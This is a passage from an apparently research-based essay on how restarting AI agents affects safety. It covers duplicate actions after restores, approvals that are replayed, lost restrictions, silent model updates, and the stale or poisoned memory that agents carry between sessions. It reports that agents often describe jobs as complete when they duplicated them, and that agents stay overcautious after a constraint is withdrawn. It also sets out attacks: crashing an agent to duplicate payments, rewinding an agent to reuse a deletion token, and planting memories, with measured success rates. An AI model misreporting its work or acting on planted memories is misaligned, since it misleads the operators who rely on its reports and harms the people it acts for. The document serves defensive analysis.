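With an idempotency key, the purchasing system could recognise the second order as a repeat. Before sending the first order at 14:03:12, the harness would generate and save a random key, say 7f3a. The purchasing system would store the key with the order. After the restart, the harness would resend the order with the same key. The purchasing system would find the key in its records and return the original confirmation number without creating a new order.

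Every copy of the request carries the same key, so at most one copy takes effect, provided that the purchasing system acts on each key only once. The harness keeps sending copies until it receives a confirmation, so exactly one order is placed if the harness eventually gets through.

A model that checks for an existing order before placing another can still place a duplicate if the first request has not yet gone through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated tasks where they had to post, bill, email or deploy something while the services timed out or returned errors. When the first request had gone through and the agent could look it up, leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated it in only 0.5 per cent of tasks. When the first request was still on its way, they looked, found nothing and sent it again, which produced a duplicate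 in 56 per cent of tasks.

Li proves that checking cannot fix this without a known limit on how late a request can arrive. Suppose that if the agent's first order were lost, it would order again and finish the job within time *T*. Suppose also that the list of orders it checks is out of date by *λ*, and that the first order is not lost but delayed by *δ*. If *δ* > *T* + *λ*, the agent sees the same things before it reorders as it would if the first order were lost, so it will reorder in this case too.

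Keys work regardless of what the agent can see. When every service accepted them, the agents used them in 98 per cent of tasks, and the share of tasks with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. Agents also reported the job as completed in 90 per cent of the tasks with duplicates, so an operator can't rely on an agent's report to find them.

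These tests involved lost messages, not restarts. A restart is arguably harder for the agent to handle. After a timeout, the agent still has a record of sending something, but an agent restored to its state at 14:03:10 has no record of sending the order and so has no particular reason to check.

### When the model writes a new request

A key helps only if the retry uses the same one, but a restored agent's model may reword the request or make up a different identifier. Conventional software avoids this problem because it runs the same code on the same saved data. A model's output can change even with deliberate randomness turned off, because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

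Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested the problem with a simulated bank and Claude Code running an open model called Qwen3-32B. The model generated a reference number for each transfer, and the bank rejected any transfer whose number it had seen before. After the agent made a transfer, a malformed reply from another service crashed it. All ten restores from the checkpoint led to a second transfer, because the model generated a new reference number each time. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. A payee who controls that other service can cause the crash deliberately, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

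A key derived from the request changes along with it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes such a key:

*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

where a hash is a function that turns its input into a short string, and practically any change to the input produces a different string. The payload is the content of the request, so a reworded order gets a new key. The timestamp bucket, which is the period in which the request falls, is another weakness after a restart. An agent that stays down long enough will retry in a later bucket and get a new key even if the wording is identical.

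The harness should therefore save the entire request and its key, then send that saved copy after a restart without calling the model. If the harness saves only the key and the model rewrites the order, the outcome depends on the receiving system. Some payment services reject a reused key if the request's details have changed. This prevents a second order, but a person may have to resolve the error.

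Zheng and colleagues propose a separate program between the agent and its tools, which would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same thing as a logged action, the program would return the earlier result without acting again. If it differed in substance, the program would block it until somebody explicitly approved a new course. The researchers haven't built this program, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be deliberately tricked.

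### One approval, several actions

A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. In one of Wu and colleagues' attacks, a user approves an invoice and LangGraph saves a checkpoint. The next step pays the invoice and then fetches a receipt from a service that the attacker controls. The payment goes through, but the attacker's service returns an error and the step fails before LangGraph records the payment. Recovery returns to the checkpoint, where the invoice is approved but unpaid, so the agent pays it a second time on the same approval.

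In that attack the agent repeats the action the user approved, but Zheng and colleagues describe how somebody could use an approval for a different action. A manager issues a single-use token that allows an agent to delete Alice's data at her request, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the token again and no record of using it, so the employee tells it to delete Bob's data instead. Both attempts at reuse succeeded when the simulated server checked only that the token was genuine, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens.

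Two attempts is a tiny sample, but the result follows from the design. If only the agent stores the record that a token has been used, restoring the agent erases that record. To prevent reuse, the purchasing system would need to mark the buyer's approval as used when it accepts the order, in a database that restoring the agent doesn't change.

Two processes that resume the same paused run can also use one approval twice. In Khan's tests, sending LangGraph the same approval again after the run had finished did no harm, but when several processes delivered it at nearly the same time, each one carried out the action. With 16 processes starting together, one approval produced 16 actions in all ten repetitions. The approval stays usable until the approved step finishes, so a slow step leaves more time for a second process to use it. Khan makes no claim about how often this happens in deployed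 systems. It could happen if a platform starts a replacement while the old process is still working and both receive the buyer's answer.

Khan also returned to a saved approval request that had already received a yes, and answered no. LangGraph stored the no but acted on the earlier yes. This happened in all 40 runs with each of two Claude models running the agent, and in the trial Khan describes in detail, the tool acted a second time. A buyer who went back to reject an order could therefore trigger it again.

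### What disappears while outside work continues

A pending approval can survive a crash if the harness saves it to durable storage. Khan tested this in the three frameworks that let an agent wait for a person's response, by killing processes during the wait, and the request was still there afterwards. The 23 LangGraph systems that lose their paused runs have a storage problem that their developers could fix.

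An agent can keep a decision after a restart and still fail to carry it out. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that CrewAI, after a restoration, retained every recorded approval but never performed 336 of 672 approved actions. The failures involved workflows with parallel or branching steps, where CrewAI no longer treated the approved step as waiting to run. All 672 rejections held, so the failures were safer than if the agent had performed actions that a person had refused.

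Losing a pending approval usually errs in the same direction, because the order doesn't go out. But the order may be only part of a job. Suppose the purchasing agent cancels a delivery from one supplier, then asks the buyer to approve a replacement order from another. If a restart erases that request, the buyer doesn't know there was anything to approve. The cancellation still stands, so the firm has no valves coming from anyone, and the sub-agent may meanwhile be writing to suppliers about the new delivery date.

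Losing a standing restriction is more dangerous, because the agent may then do what it was told not to do. Suppose the buyer tells the agent one afternoon not to order from Harlan until the two firms have settled a disputed invoice. This time the agent's checkpoints are in working memory, and the nightly job continues the same conversation. A restart that evening erases the conversation, including the instruction. At two in the morning the scheduler starts the agent, which finds that valves are running low and that Harlan is cheapest. The token is valid and the amount is below the limit for approval, so the agent places the order.

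The 99 failing systems in Mastouri and colleagues' study lose conversations, paused runs or memories, but nobody has measured how many of those contained an instruction not to do something. A restriction can disappear this way if the instruction exists only in the lost state and the agent can still act without it. The three coding agents that lose a tightened permission setting when a session resumes have the same weakness.

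If the buyer had blocked Harlan in the purchasing system itself, the order would have failed whether or not the agent remembered the dispute.

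## Whether a restart restores the configuration that was evaluated

Before the purchasing agent went live, the firm tested it on sample supplier mail and checked that it asked for approval for purchases above the set amount. Months later the agent does something strange, and its operator restarts it, hoping to get back the agent that passed those tests. This only works if the restart restores everything the test results depended on.

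### What an evaluation covers

An evaluated configuration has eight parts. The table assumes that the firm ran its tests in January.

| Part | What the firm tested in January | Who or what can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model that the provider then served | The provider |
| Sampling settings | The randomness of the output and the length of the model's reasoning | The firm, or the harness's maker through new defaults |
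| Harness version | The version installed that week | The harness's maker |
| Instructions | The standing prompt, including the approval rule | The firm and the harness's maker |
| Tools and their descriptions | Stock lookup and order placement | Whoever runs the tool server |
| Permissions | The approval limit and the token's rights | The firm's administrators |
| Stored state | An empty notes file and vector store | The agent, in every session |
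| Environment | A test copy of the purchasing system and sample mail | Suppliers, other software and the time of year |

A restart doesn't return any of these to its January value, because it loads whatever versions are in place at the time. If the process has been running for weeks, a restart can even take the agent further from the tested configuration, because updates installed during those weeks often take effect only at the next start.

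### Why a test with empty notes doesn't cover later sessions

The probability that the agent takes action *a* on input *x* is a function of three things:

P(*a* | *x*) = *F*(*a*, *x*; *θ*, *H*, *m*)

Here *θ* is the weights, *H* is the harness with its settings, instructions, tools and permissions, *m* is the stored state, and *x* is what the environment supplies. The agent starts with *m*₀, and each session can change it, so after *n* sessions the agent runs with *m*ₙ. The firm measured the agent's failure rate at *m*₀. The failure rate at *m*ₙ depends on how *F* responds to changes in *m*, and the firm's tests never varied *m*.

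Two agents could behave identically whenever the notes file is empty, but if someone adds a note about approvals, such as "Harlan: no approval needed", one ignores it and the other obeys it. No number of tests with an empty file could show which agent the firm has.

An episodic agent doesn't have this problem because it begins every task at *m*₀. Ding and colleagues point out that such an agent also meets several safety requirements trivially. For example, it can't leave behind copies of a deleted record, because it keeps no records between tasks. An agent can therefore pass all tests that cover only one task without being tested on how it handles deletion.

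Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that risk can build up across sessions while each exchange looks acceptable, and that evaluators should assess whole sequences of interactions. Their perspective paper contains no new measurements, but Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested an attack of this form, where an agent stores a hostile instruction in one session and acts on it in a later one.

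### The argument from restart to safety

An operator who relies on a restart is making an argument like this:

- The evaluation supports a claim about configuration *C*, for instance that the agent asks for approval above the limit.
- A restart returns the agent to *C*.
- The claim therefore holds again after the restart.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Whether a restart returns the agent to *C* depends on what has changed since the tests, and the answer differs across five versions of the purchasing agent.

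If nothing has changed and the stored state is still empty, the agent returns to *C*. The January results then apply as well as they did before, but they are still statistical. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0 per cent for GPT-4. One good run after a restart is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone.

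If the notes have grown since the January tests, the restarted agent has the tested weights and harness but loads the longer notes, *m*ₙ, from the volume. The restart therefore doesn't restore the configuration that was evaluated, and the January tests can't show whether the difference matters.

In another version, the notes are still empty, but the team that runs the tool server has changed the order tool. In January the tool created a draft order for someone to release, and now it sends the order immediately. Its name is the same, but the team has added a sentence to its description, which the harness puts in the model's context. Nothing on the agent's own machine has changed, so comparing its files with a January backup will show no difference. A restart loads the new description and doesn't bring back the old tool.

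The two remaining versions, with new weights behind the same model name and with an updated harness, have happened to real products.

### New weights behind the same model name

A model's name may identify one fixed snapshot, or it may be an alias that the provider can point at a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented names that keep a customer on one snapshot, and only two published a central list of the snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has switched the name between several versions of its model. If the firm tested the purchasing agent under a name like that, the restarted agent would request the same name but might get different weights.

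A newer model is often better overall but worse at something the agent relies on. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models on the same coding prompts. One wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data that a program expecting the old format might not accept. Model changes can also affect safety. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a study by Kirgis and others, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, which the provider could point to a different version. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

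A fixed snapshot should prevent this, but some researchers have found that behaviour changed under fixed names too. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models Facchini audited in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. Under the same identifier, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but the preference was about four fifths as large as before. Facchini calls a change in how the provider serves the same model "version drift", and the replacement or removal of the model "product drift".

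*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar case with a Claude model. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but the model used its extended reasoning on 59 per cent of repeated questions in June and on all of them later. The paper attributes this change to the software that serves the model and concludes that keeping the weights fixed does not guarantee the same behavior.

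A third case is more doubtful. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment repeated on one dated snapshot of GPT-4o. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the experiment, such as code that misreads the model's replies, could also produce eight exact zeros, although the researchers checked the protocol and the identifier.

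### Detecting a changed model from outside

Customers can't inspect the weights, but they can watch for changes in the output. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next even when the model is the same, so the researchers averaged each token's value over many requests. They then compared two periods:

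*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ | *āᵢ*⁽¹⁾ − *āᵢ*⁽²⁾ |

where *n* is the number of tokens and *āᵢ*⁽¹⁾ and *āᵢ*⁽²⁾ are token *i*'s average values in the two periods. A large *S* suggests a change. In laboratory tests, the method could pick up a single step of further training.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights. None occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. The researchers couldn't confirm the changes because two providers said they couldn't share details and two others didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or serving software.

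Many providers don't return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using inputs where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One was at the host Together AI, whose public changelog confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

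Both samples contain many low-cost hosts of open models, so the purchasing firm shouldn't assume that its own provider changes models at these rates. The firm could run such a check after every restart for very little money. But *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and send only those to the original model, which would defeat some of these checks.

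### An updated harness: Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company found no fault in the API, which other customers' software uses to call the model, or in the systems that run the model.

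On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits were making the product appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

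The third change, on 26 March, involved stored state as well as software. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, so that the session would resume faster. Because of a bug, it discarded the reasoning again on every later turn "for the rest of that process". The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Two sessions with the same weights and harness could therefore behave differently because one had been idle for more than an hour.

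The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. According to InfoQ (2026), the problems weren't caught earlier because staff were using different builds from customers, the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect the 3 per cent drop. InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the model had begun editing code sooner and researching less. The timing and symptoms broadly match Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm all of her claims.

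Restarting the process would probably have helped for a while, because the fault lasted only as long as the process. But the restarted program would still have had the bug, and would have failed again the next time a session sat idle for an hour. An operator who saw the improvement could easily have concluded that the restart had fixed the agent. The bug was fixed by a new version on 10 April, which was also a different harness from the one tested before March.

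### How soon the evidence goes out of date

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, estimated how long test results stay useful for Zara, a deployed agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. They assessed nine aspects, including delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation, and the researchers combined these into one index.

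Two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Because the stricter reviewer joined halfway through, the unadjusted scores showed almost no trend, while the adjusted index rose by 0.53 standard deviations. A firm that compares an agent's scores before and after a restart could similarly misjudge whether the agent had changed if different people did the scoring.

The researchers then asked how much the index moved between the firm's three logged deployments. They modelled the movement as a random walk, in which each week adds an independent random step. The variances of independent steps add up, so the uncertainty *h* weeks after the last test is

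variance(*h*) = *P* + *qh*

where *P* is the uncertainty that remained just after the last batch and *q* is the variance of one week's step. The estimated step had a standard deviation of 0.086, so *q* is about 0.0074, and the reported forecasts imply that *P* is about 0.003. The largest change across a deployment was 0.20 standard deviations, which is 0.04 when squared. The uncertainty reaches that size when

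*h* = (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks

After five weeks without a new test, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed as much as it did at its biggest deployment, even if nobody had deployed anything in that time.

Fourteen batches are too few to estimate *q* well, and the 95 per cent interval for the five-week figure runs from 1 to 21 weeks. The random walk also fits poorly, because most of the unexplained movement was a single improvement in late May, weeks after the last deployment. When the researchers added a jump of any size to the model at that point, the estimate of the remaining drift fell to zero. The data therefore look more like one unexplained jump in five months than a steady decline in the value of the evidence, and the five-week figure shouldn't become a general rule for retesting.

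Zhang and Esposito can't say what caused the jump. Somebody may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the provider may have updated the model under the same name, or different kinds of candidates may have started applying. A restart would undo none of these. The index also measures interview quality rather than safety, so it can rise while a safety problem gets worse. The April deployment coincided with both a higher index and a rise of 4.7 percentage points in critical failures.

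### What pinning and attestation can establish

A firm can prevent many of these changes by pinning versions, which means configuring the software to load one exact version of each component. For containers, the strictest form uses an image digest, a hash of the image's contents. A digest matches only one image, while a label such as "latest" may later refer to a different one. If the purchasing agent starts from a pinned digest, a replacement container has the same harness, libraries and built-in instructions as the one the firm tested.

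The digest doesn't cover a model that runs on a provider's servers. The firm can request a dated snapshot, but has to trust the provider to serve that snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies they scored published enough for an outsider to verify that the model served was the one in its safety documents. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. They worked from public documents, so they may have missed something that a company discloses only to its customers. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid this problem by hashing the weights file.

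Remote attestation can provide stronger evidence about a distant machine. Special hardware in the server computes hashes of the software as it loads and signs them with a key that the server's operator can't extract. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. This shows which software the machine started, if the hardware is sound and the hashes cover all the software that matters. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a particular output came from a particular model. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) describe one method that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a busy service. They also describe one that needs much less computation but still depends on the provider's cooperation.

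All these methods compare something with a fixed reference value. The purchasing agent's notes are supposed to change every day, so they shouldn't match a hash from January. The firm could save a new hash after each session and check it before the next one. That would reveal whether anyone had altered the file between sessions, but it wouldn't catch a harmful note the agent itself wrote during a session, because the new hash would be computed from the file with that note in it. Pinning can hold *θ* and *H* close to their tested values, but the agent still runs with *m*ₙ.

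### Testing many stored states

Evaluators can test an agent with accumulated notes as well as empty ones. They could put the agent through months of simulated work, save its stored state at many points, and run the same tests from each one. They could also use copies of the notes from live agents. If the agent behaved well across a wide range of states, the firm would have some reason to trust it after a restart even though its notes had grown.

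If evaluators test the agent in *k* states drawn at random from those it will actually reach, and it passes in all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3/*k* of such states. With 300 states the limit is about 1 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000. The agent's output is partly random, so each state also needs several runs.

Drawing the states at random from the right population is harder than running the tests. Twenty notes, each present or absent, allow more than a million combinations, and next year's notes will mention suppliers the firm hasn't dealt with yet. An attacker who plants a note will choose one that causes trouble, so a low average failure rate gives little protection against memory poisoning. The states must also include more than notes. The fault in Claude Code depended on how long a session had been idle,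 which a collection of notes files would not have captured.

An update to the model or the harness changes *F*, so the evaluators would have to run the tests again. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple way to compare two versions of a system:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, refusing or authorising an action. *D* is the share of requests on which the two versions choose differently, and people then inspect those requests. For an agent with memory, evaluators would need to repeat the comparison from each saved state. *D* also misses some errors. If both versions place an order but the new one orders ten times as many valves, the kind of outcome is the same and *D* doesn't change.

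Some claims don't need this much testing. For example, if the purchasing system itself enforces the approval limit, the firm only has to test that system. How the agent handles orders below the limit still depends on its stored state.

### When EU law requires a new assessment

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market or into service. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. The Act defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An agent that screens job applicants would generally be high-risk, but a purchasing agent that orders valves probably isn't.

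Under the Act, when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to it do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exception, such a system might need a new assessment every time it learned something.

It's less clear how this applies to an agent whose weights stay fixed while its notes grow. If adding notes counts as continued learning, a recruitment agent's documentation might say that the agent will record each manager's preferred interview times, and those notes would then be changes planned in advance. A note telling the agent to skip human review of rejected applicants would be much harder to defend as a planned change, even though the agent stores it in the same file. Restarting the agent is not in itself a modification and does not reverse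 earlier ones.

Replacing a model's weights while keeping its name could count as a substantial modification if nobody had planned for the change and it affected compliance, but the company using the system may not know that the weights changed. Abraham and Bucknall criticize current rules for using terms such as "substantial" change without making clear when a provider has to disclose a change or evaluate the system again. They propose specific triggers based on new capabilities, changed behaviour and changed components. Facchini wants every response to identify the model version that produced it, and wants audits when the model changes rather than at fixed intervals.

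Both proposals mainly address changes that a provider makes. If the agent writes a harmful line into its own notes, the model version stays the same, and the firm has to find the line on its own.

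## How stored memory changes an agent's behaviour

Suppose the purchasing agent's notes file contains the false line "Marlow is our approved supplier for brass valves". The line may once have been true, if the firm approved Marlow in January and dropped it in August. The agent may have written it after the buyer accepted three quotes from Marlow in a row, although nobody had approved the company beyond those purchases. Or Marlow may have put text in its online catalogue that led the agent to save the claim.

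The line is identical in all three cases, and the next session loads it each time because the notes file survives a restart. The restart clears only the context in which the agent read the catalogue or drew its conclusion, so nothing in the new session indicates that the line is doubtful.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps its memory files until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. A note in memory can therefore outlast the only record of how it got there, and an operator may be unable to trace it.

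### How a false note leads to an order

The note costs the firm money only if the agent stores it, retrieves it later and then acts on it:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

Agents differ in how they store memories. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that in Cline and Gemini CLI the model itself writes the memories. In Codex CLI, a background process extracts memories from recent sessions and a sub-agent merges them, so the model doing the work does not save them itself. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. One order from Marlow, for example, could become the agent's standard way of buying valves.

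Agents differ just as much in how they retrieve memories. Hermes, an open-source agent, copies its memory into the standing instructions at the start of each session, so the Marlow line would be in the context whatever the task. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, looks in its memory only when the model calls a search tool, so the line would enter the context only if the model searched for something like valve suppliers.

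When valve stock is low and the false note about Marlow is in its context, the model might order from Marlow, or it might look Marlow up in the purchasing system, find the account closed and ask the buyer. An experiment that reports only how often the model places the bad order can't distinguish a model that rejects false notes from one whose search didn't retrieve them.

### Records that were once true

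An append-only memory adds records and never removes them. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and they changed the right answer partway through without telling it. Append-only memory did well while the facts were stable, but in the 40 tasks after a full reversal it succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for an agent with no memory. A version that worked on real files gave almost the same result, 20 per cent against 30.

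A fixed program made the choices in both versions, with no language model involved. The figures therefore measure how much worse the results can get when an agent follows old records, but not how often a real model would follow them.

Letting new records overwrite old ones didn't help in this simulation. The agent saved only what had worked, and it kept failing because it followed the outdated record, so it had nothing new to save. An agent that always tries Marlow first could similarly go a long time without learning who the new supplier is.

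Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let *ξ* be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated record, *η* the probability that it then follows that record, and *b* the gain in success from records that are still correct. The agent would do better without memory if

*ξη* > *b*

If the agent retrieves an outdated supplier note for half of its orders and follows it in 40 per cent of those cases, it gets 20 per cent of all its orders wrong for this reason. Its other notes would have to prevent mistakes in at least 20 per cent of orders to make up for that.

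In a separate test that did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions from a list of facts, some of which replaced earlier ones. It answered 58 per cent correctly when the store kept every version of a fact and 89 per cent when the store kept only the newest.

Finding the newest version is harder in ordinary notes. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) points out that a similarity search gives the old and new values nearly identical scores, because both are about the same thing. Differences in wording also make the current value harder to find. In one test in *StaleBench* (2026), the store returned the current fact first 95 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent when new entries used a shortened name. Given a message about "Marlow", the software might not find the old entry for "Marlow Fluid Controls Ltd", and would then leave that entry unchanged.

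A model can also have the current facts in its context and still answer from old ones. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark whose prompts contain every fact the model needs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and two AI judges attributed 16 of the failures to outdated or incomplete use of those facts. Human reviewers tended to attribute fewer failures to this cause.

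The same researchers then wrote 234 scenarios, each spread over 18 or more sessions, in which facts changed and the final question depended on the current state. Some errors involved figures calculated from facts that later changed. For example, the purchasing agent's notes might correctly record that the factory has halved production but still contain the reorder quantity for full production. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method they tried answered 20.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Their own method, which records which facts depend on which, answered 36.3 per cent. They designed the scenarios to defeat simple shortcuts such as trusting the latest mention of a fact, so an ordinary deployment should do better.

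New information sometimes undermines an old record without directly contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when this happens. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) reports results on that test for several memory systems, all running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Mem0, a memory product for agents, the model handled 10 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 56 per cent when it received the whole history instead.

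Asking an agent whether it knows about a change is a poor way to check that it will act on it. According to the review *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), models can state that a fact has changed and then fail to use the change in their final answer. Agents also seldom look up where a note came from. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited six memories, including a constraint that a newer record had withdrawn, and could check only two sources. They checked the constraint's source in about one episode in five, and about three quarters of their decisions followed the withdrawn constraint. Outdated notes can therefore make an agent act too cautiously as well as too freely. The purchasing agent might still refuse to order from Harlan months after the two firms settled their dispute.

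A software update can also change how an agent's memory system handles old facts. *StaleBench* found that Mem0 stopped judging conflicts between old and new facts from one release to the next, although its documented interface stayed the same. An agent restarted after such an update keeps its stored notes, but the software applies different rules when reading them.

### Lessons the agent draws from its own work

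An agent can also store a conclusion that was never true. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens without an attacker. Repeated summarising can gradually distort a fact, and an agent can reinforce a poor way of working by reusing it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often either occurs.

Chen and colleagues explain why a bad habit can look like a good lesson. A self-evolving agent tends to keep what worked. If the purchasing agent once skipped the second quote and the valves arrived on time, it has evidence that skipping saves a day but not that the firm permits it, and it never learns what the second quote would have been. A note that "one quote is enough" would therefore pass any test based on results.

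Letting unused notes fade may not remove this one. One formula that Lam and colleagues discuss gives each note the relevance

*w* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time since the agent last retrieved the note successfully, and *s* and *k* control how quickly relevance falls. With *s* at 30 days and *k* at 1, a note that nobody uses falls to 0.37 after a month. If the nightly job retrieves the line about quotes every day, its relevance never falls below 0.97. The mistaken notes that the agent uses most are the last to fade.

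*The Memory Trap* (2026) tests whether Claude models and GPT-5.6 learn mistaken lessons from past conversations. Each model has ordinary conversations with a simulated user and keeps a note about that user for later sessions. The researchers then load the note before a new task, such as grading a mathematical proof, to see whether it changes what the model does. In one version, the simulated user objects when the agent asks for confirmation and approves when it acts without asking. The paper concludes that agents overgeneralize from harmless interactions like these. An agent that learns a user dislikes being asked about small things may then not ask in a task where it should.

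Chen and colleagues also cite experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe, both on the web and in embodied settings such as robotics. They reviewed 683 papers but found little evidence about what happens when an agent continues to learn after a repair. That gap matters for restarts because a restarted agent goes back to the same work and can learn the same unsafe behaviour again.

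### Notes that somebody else planted

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in a memory store. The attacker doesn't have to be present when the agent uses the content, which may be many restarts later.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured storage, retrieval and action separately for six models. They hid hostile text in news articles, code, legal filings and other documents, and checked whether the assistant saved a false memory about its user. They then put planted memories among harmless ones and began a new session without the document. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the results in per cent were:

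| Model | Stored, when the model writes its own memory | Stored, when a separate program writes it | Retrieved on a related request | Acted on once retrieved, on a related request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 59.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 95 | 82 |
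| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5 | 82.5 | 95 | 80 |

On unrelated requests, the software retrieved the planted memory 13 to 18 per cent of the time, and the models acted on it in 6 to 17 per cent of the sessions where they had it.

The paper's headline figure of 60 to 89 per cent comes from the last column. It counts only memories that the agent had already stored and retrieved, although the conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes it as a share of successful injections. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a separate memory program, the combined rate for all three steps is about 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60, or 3 per cent. Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates of 3 to 66 per cent on related requests and at most 5 per cent on unrelated ones.

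Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored these memories, but when the researchers put them in the store for every model, it acted on 60 per cent of those it retrieved. Its low storage rate gives little protection to a firm that switches to it from another model and keeps the existing notes file, because Sonnet would read whatever the old model had accepted.

The harness also affects whether an agent stores planted memories. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer of them when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted most of the planted memories meant to influence its actions, even in more permissive setups. The researchers suggest this may come from its safety training.

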